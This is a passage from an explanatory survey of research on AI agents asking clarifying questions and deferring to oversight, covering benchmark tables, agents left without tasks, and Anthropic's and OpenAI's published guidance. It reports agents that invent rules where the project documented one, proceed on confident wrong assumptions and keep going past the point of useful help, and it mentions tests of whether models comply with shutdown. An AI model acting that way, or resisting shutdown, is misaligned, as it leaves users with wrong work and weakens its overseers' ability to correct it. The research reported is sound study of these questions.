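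### Telling clear requests from unclear ones

An agent that asked about everything would look very deferential in these tests. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) checked for this by giving agents either a full report of a real software bug or a summary without most of the details. It also varied how strongly the prompt encouraged questions. The table shows how often each model responded correctly, which meant asking when given a summary and not asking when given a full report. A model that never asked would score 50 percent.

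| Model | Told it may ask | Told to check for gaps | Told asking is critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74% | 74% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 60% | 84% | 76% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 54% | 57% | 63% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 69% | 57% | 51% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48% | 47% | 52% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Qwen 3 Coder never asked any questions. When told to check for gaps, Llama 3.1 asked questions on 91 percent of the summaries and 95 percent of the full reports. Only the two Sonnet models ever scored above 70 percent. Vijayvargiya and colleagues counted only questions asked in the first three turns, so an agent that noticed a gap later got no credit.

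Trinh and colleagues designed their test around such gaps. Each of their 300 tasks has three to five, most of which become apparent only after the agent starts work. When Claude Opus 4.6 could see only the written request for a database task, its questions covered 11 percent of the gaps, compared with 61 percent when it could explore the database. The table shows the results for database tasks, where a task counts as solved if the model succeeded in at least one of three attempts.

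| Model | Solved with full information | Solved when it had to ask | Gaps it asked about | Questions that hit a gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86% | 5% | 14% | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 17% | 23% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 35% | 59% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 39% | 61% | 54% |

Models from different developers failed in different ways. The GPT models rarely noticed that anything was missing and worked confidently from wrong assumptions. Gemini asked broad questions that often missed the point, and Claude often recognized a problem without resolving it. In software tasks, no model asked about more than 36 percent of the gaps, and only 26 percent of Claude's questions addressed one.

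Trinh and colleagues regard these patterns as stable properties of the models. That may be true of the versions they tested, but it doesn't hold across all of a developer's models. GPT-5.2 asked the most in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, and Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) criticize it in *LHAW* for asking too much. GPT-5.4, a later model from the same company, asked about few of the gaps in Trinh and colleagues' tasks. The tests differ, so differences between the models may not explain all of the change.

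Wording also affects whether a model detects missing information. Pu and colleagues found that a vague phrase such as "the file" often led agents to make a confident wrong assumption, while deleting the detail altogether could help them detect the omission. Similarly, Huang and colleagues found that agents asked about a missing goal more than twice as often as about an ambiguous one.

Some agents don't ask for clarification even when their instructions are corrupted. *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026) looked at 62 cases in which GPT-5.6-Sol completed a simulated science task with the full instructions but failed with corrupted ones. The model could have asked for the missing requirement, but in 59 cases it asked nothing. In one kind of failure, it put something in the wrong box without asking for the missing sorting rule.

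Other agents keep trying even when they have evidence that they can't finish a task. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave eight models repair tasks that required outside help. In nearly every run the agent collected enough evidence to see this, yet in 34 percent of them it kept trying until its budget ran out. Giving agents a tool for handing the problem to someone else cut that share to 7 percent.

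### Whether asking improves the result

Agents usually do much better when they ask questions. When Vijayvargiya and colleagues required agents to question a simulated user about the summaries, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89 percent of the success rate it had with full reports, and Llama 3.1 reached 54 percent. Pu and colleagues removed two details from each task in a set of tool-use tasks. The five models they tested solved between 36 and 44 percent of these tasks without asking questions, and between 66 and 81 percent when they asked.

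*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on larger projects, based on 100 freelance software jobs that each paid at least $4,000. The agent first questions a simulated client, then writes the program alone.

| Share of projects that passed every test | GPT-5.6 Luna | GLM-5.3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| No questions | 6% | 5% |
| Questions before coding | 49% | 39% |
| Full requirements from the start | 75% | 71% |

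GPT-6 Astra, the best of the nine models tested, passed 67 percent when asking questions. The agents tended to stop asking too soon. By then they had fully uncovered an average of only 34 to 54 percent of the hidden requirements, depending on the model.

When Li and colleagues let the two models in the table keep asking questions while they wrote code, Luna's pass rate fell from 49 to 26 percent and Flash's from 39 to 13 percent. The agents also gave worse answers when quizzed on what the client wanted. Li and colleagues suggest that the agents may have mixed up the client's latest answers with their own earlier assumptions. The result does not contradict Good's theorem, because the theorem assumes an agent that uses new information well, and these agents evidently did not.

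In these tests somebody knows the missing detail, but Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives*, consider users who don't know everything their own project needs. In one example, a shop's checkout keeps timing out and the owner asks for a feature that retries the payment. The logs show that customers have usually been charged already, so the feature would charge them twice. The owner doesn't know this, so an agent would need to read the logs rather than ask.

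Liu and colleagues told some agents to treat the instruction as complete and others to treat it as evidence of what the project needs, much as the robot in the lava example treated its written reward. Across eight leading models, agents told to treat the instruction as evidence met 16 to 34 percentage points more of the requirements on the first attempt, but few of these attempts met every requirement. GPT-5.6-Sol completed 64 percent of tasks when the instructions spelled everything out and 11 percent when they didn't, while Kimi-K3 completed 75 and 22 percent.

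In 72 of 100 failures that Liu and colleagues examined, the agent had mishandled evidence about the requirements. Some agents invented a rule instead of using the one the project documented, and others changed nothing after running a check that showed the fault. Telling an agent to doubt its instructions gives it a reason to look further, but it still has to interpret what it finds.

### Agents with no task

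In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) prompted six models that they had no external task and could do what they wanted. Each model did three runs of ten cycles, with a memory it could write to and a way to message a human operator. Szeider sorted the runs into three patterns.

| Model | Carried out projects | Ran experiments on itself | Theorized about its own nature |
|---|---|---|---|
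| GPT-5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Grok 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In one run, o3 designed a search method inspired by ants, wrote code for it and looked for bugs. In another, Gemini predicted its own next action, got it wrong and revised its theory of itself.

Since all the runs used the same prompt, the differences between GPT-5 and Claude Opus must come from the models (or their settings, which also varied a little). Grok's runs show that the model doesn't always determine the pattern. The situation may matter too. The prompt described the agent as "designed for continuous exploration" and had it write private notes to itself, which could easily encourage introspection. Szeider didn't vary the prompt and ran each model only three times. Szeider thinks the patterns probably reflect training data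 and model design, not real self-awareness.

The agents did not share a tendency to ask what they should do. Claude Sonnet sent the operator an average of 8.3 messages per run, GPT-5 sent 2.3 and o3 sent 0.7. The experiment also does not show whether an agent unsure of its goal would keep its options open. The agents had been told there was no task, so they had no particular reason to wait for one, and they had almost nothing to preserve or acquire.

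### What developers tell their models

Developers also make the argument from uncertainty in their published guidance. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) attributes most foreseeable cases of unsafe AI to models with harmful values, too little knowledge, or too little wisdom to act well on good values. It asks Claude to generally put safety first when aims conflict, which includes not undermining appropriate human oversight during the current period of AI development. Its stated reason is that today's models may be mistaken or have flawed values without anyone noticing.

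This differs from Rob's reason for deferring. Rob doubts what Alice wants, while Anthropic doubts whether training has given Claude the values Anthropic intended, and asks Claude to take that doubt about itself seriously. If Claude does, its uncertainty covers the kind of mistake that worried Yudkowsky, an error in how the agent learned its objective. But the constitution gives oversight a general priority instead of leaving Claude to calculate each time whether oversight is worthwhile. That is closer to Nayebi's ranked scores than to the off-switch game.

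OpenAI gives a different reason in *Our approach to the Model Spec*. The Model Spec is its public description of how its models should behave. OpenAI says that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, and that its models should not pursue that goal autonomously. They should follow a chain of command made up of the Spec and applicable instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. The company says it values human autonomy and intellectual freedom. If it trained models to obey only the instructions it thought good for society, it would be deciding moral questions for a great many people.

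That argument is about who should decide, so it would apply even to a model that knew exactly what was good for everyone. OpenAI adds that the Spec's preamble still matters because it should help resolve ambiguity in how to apply the Spec. This advice is for a model unsure of what the Spec requires. Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI isn't asking the model here to doubt its own values.

### Trained conduct and reasons to defer

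Developers also train models to behave as the guidance describes. Azar (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* that Anthropic uses the constitution in training to produce synthetic data and rank responses. So when a Claude model accepts oversight and explains that its values might be flawed, it may be repeating an explanation it learned along with the behavior. Even if the explanation is correct, it may not be why the model defers.

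Models can be trained to ask questions in the same way. Trinh and colleagues gave a model with 32 billion parameters a reward of 0.3 for each question that identified a gap and a penalty of 0.1 for each that was irrelevant or repeated, plus a final reward for the share of gaps it found. The model asked better questions and solved more tasks. Training on databases also helped with software and vice versa, so the model had learned something that applied to more than one kind of work. *CLEAT* (2026) describes another trained agent, which asked a question before answering 86 percent of vague instructions. Trinh and colleagues reward the questions themselves, whereas Rob asks only because Alice's answer may improve the outcome.

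The off-switch theorem and its extensions suggest how to tell the two apart. An agent that asks because it is uncertain should ask more when a mistake would be more serious, and less when asking is more burdensome or the answers are less reliable. The tests only partly support this. Agents ask more when the goal is missing than when it is ambiguous, but they seldom ask about limits, even where exceeding them could expose secrets. Encouragement in the prompt could make a calculating agent ask more, since it suggests that questions are welcome. That could explain why Claude Sonnet 3.5 overlooked 81 percent of the summaries under the neutral prompt and 9 percent when told to check for gaps, but not why DeepSeek-V2 asked less as the prompt encouraged questions more.

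Researchers have tested whether language models comply with instructions to shut down, and the results vary with the model and the wording. Compliance alone wouldn't show that a model was unsure of its objective, because training can reward compliance directly. A more informative experiment would keep the request the same and vary the stakes, the effort of asking and the reliability of the person who answers.
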